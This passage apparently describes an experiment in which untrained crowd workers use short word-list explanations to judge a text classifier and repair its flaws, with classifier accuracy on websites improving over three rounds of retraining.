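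Workers did much better when an algorithm picked documents whose explanations covered many of the important words than when the documents were chosen at random. Explanations had the same maximum length in both cases, so the difference came from which explanations the workers saw together, not from k.

In another test, workers tried to repair the flawed classifier by marking words that it should stop using. Ten people did this in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new people then worked on each of the 10 classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the websites rose substantially, although the workers had no training in machine learning and spent less than four minutes on each round.

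Each explanation listed only ten words, but workers based these repairs on ten explanations per round, or up to 100 words. When the algorithm chose the documents, workers had removed an average of about 200 words from each final classifier. A single list would have shown only a small part of what was wrong.
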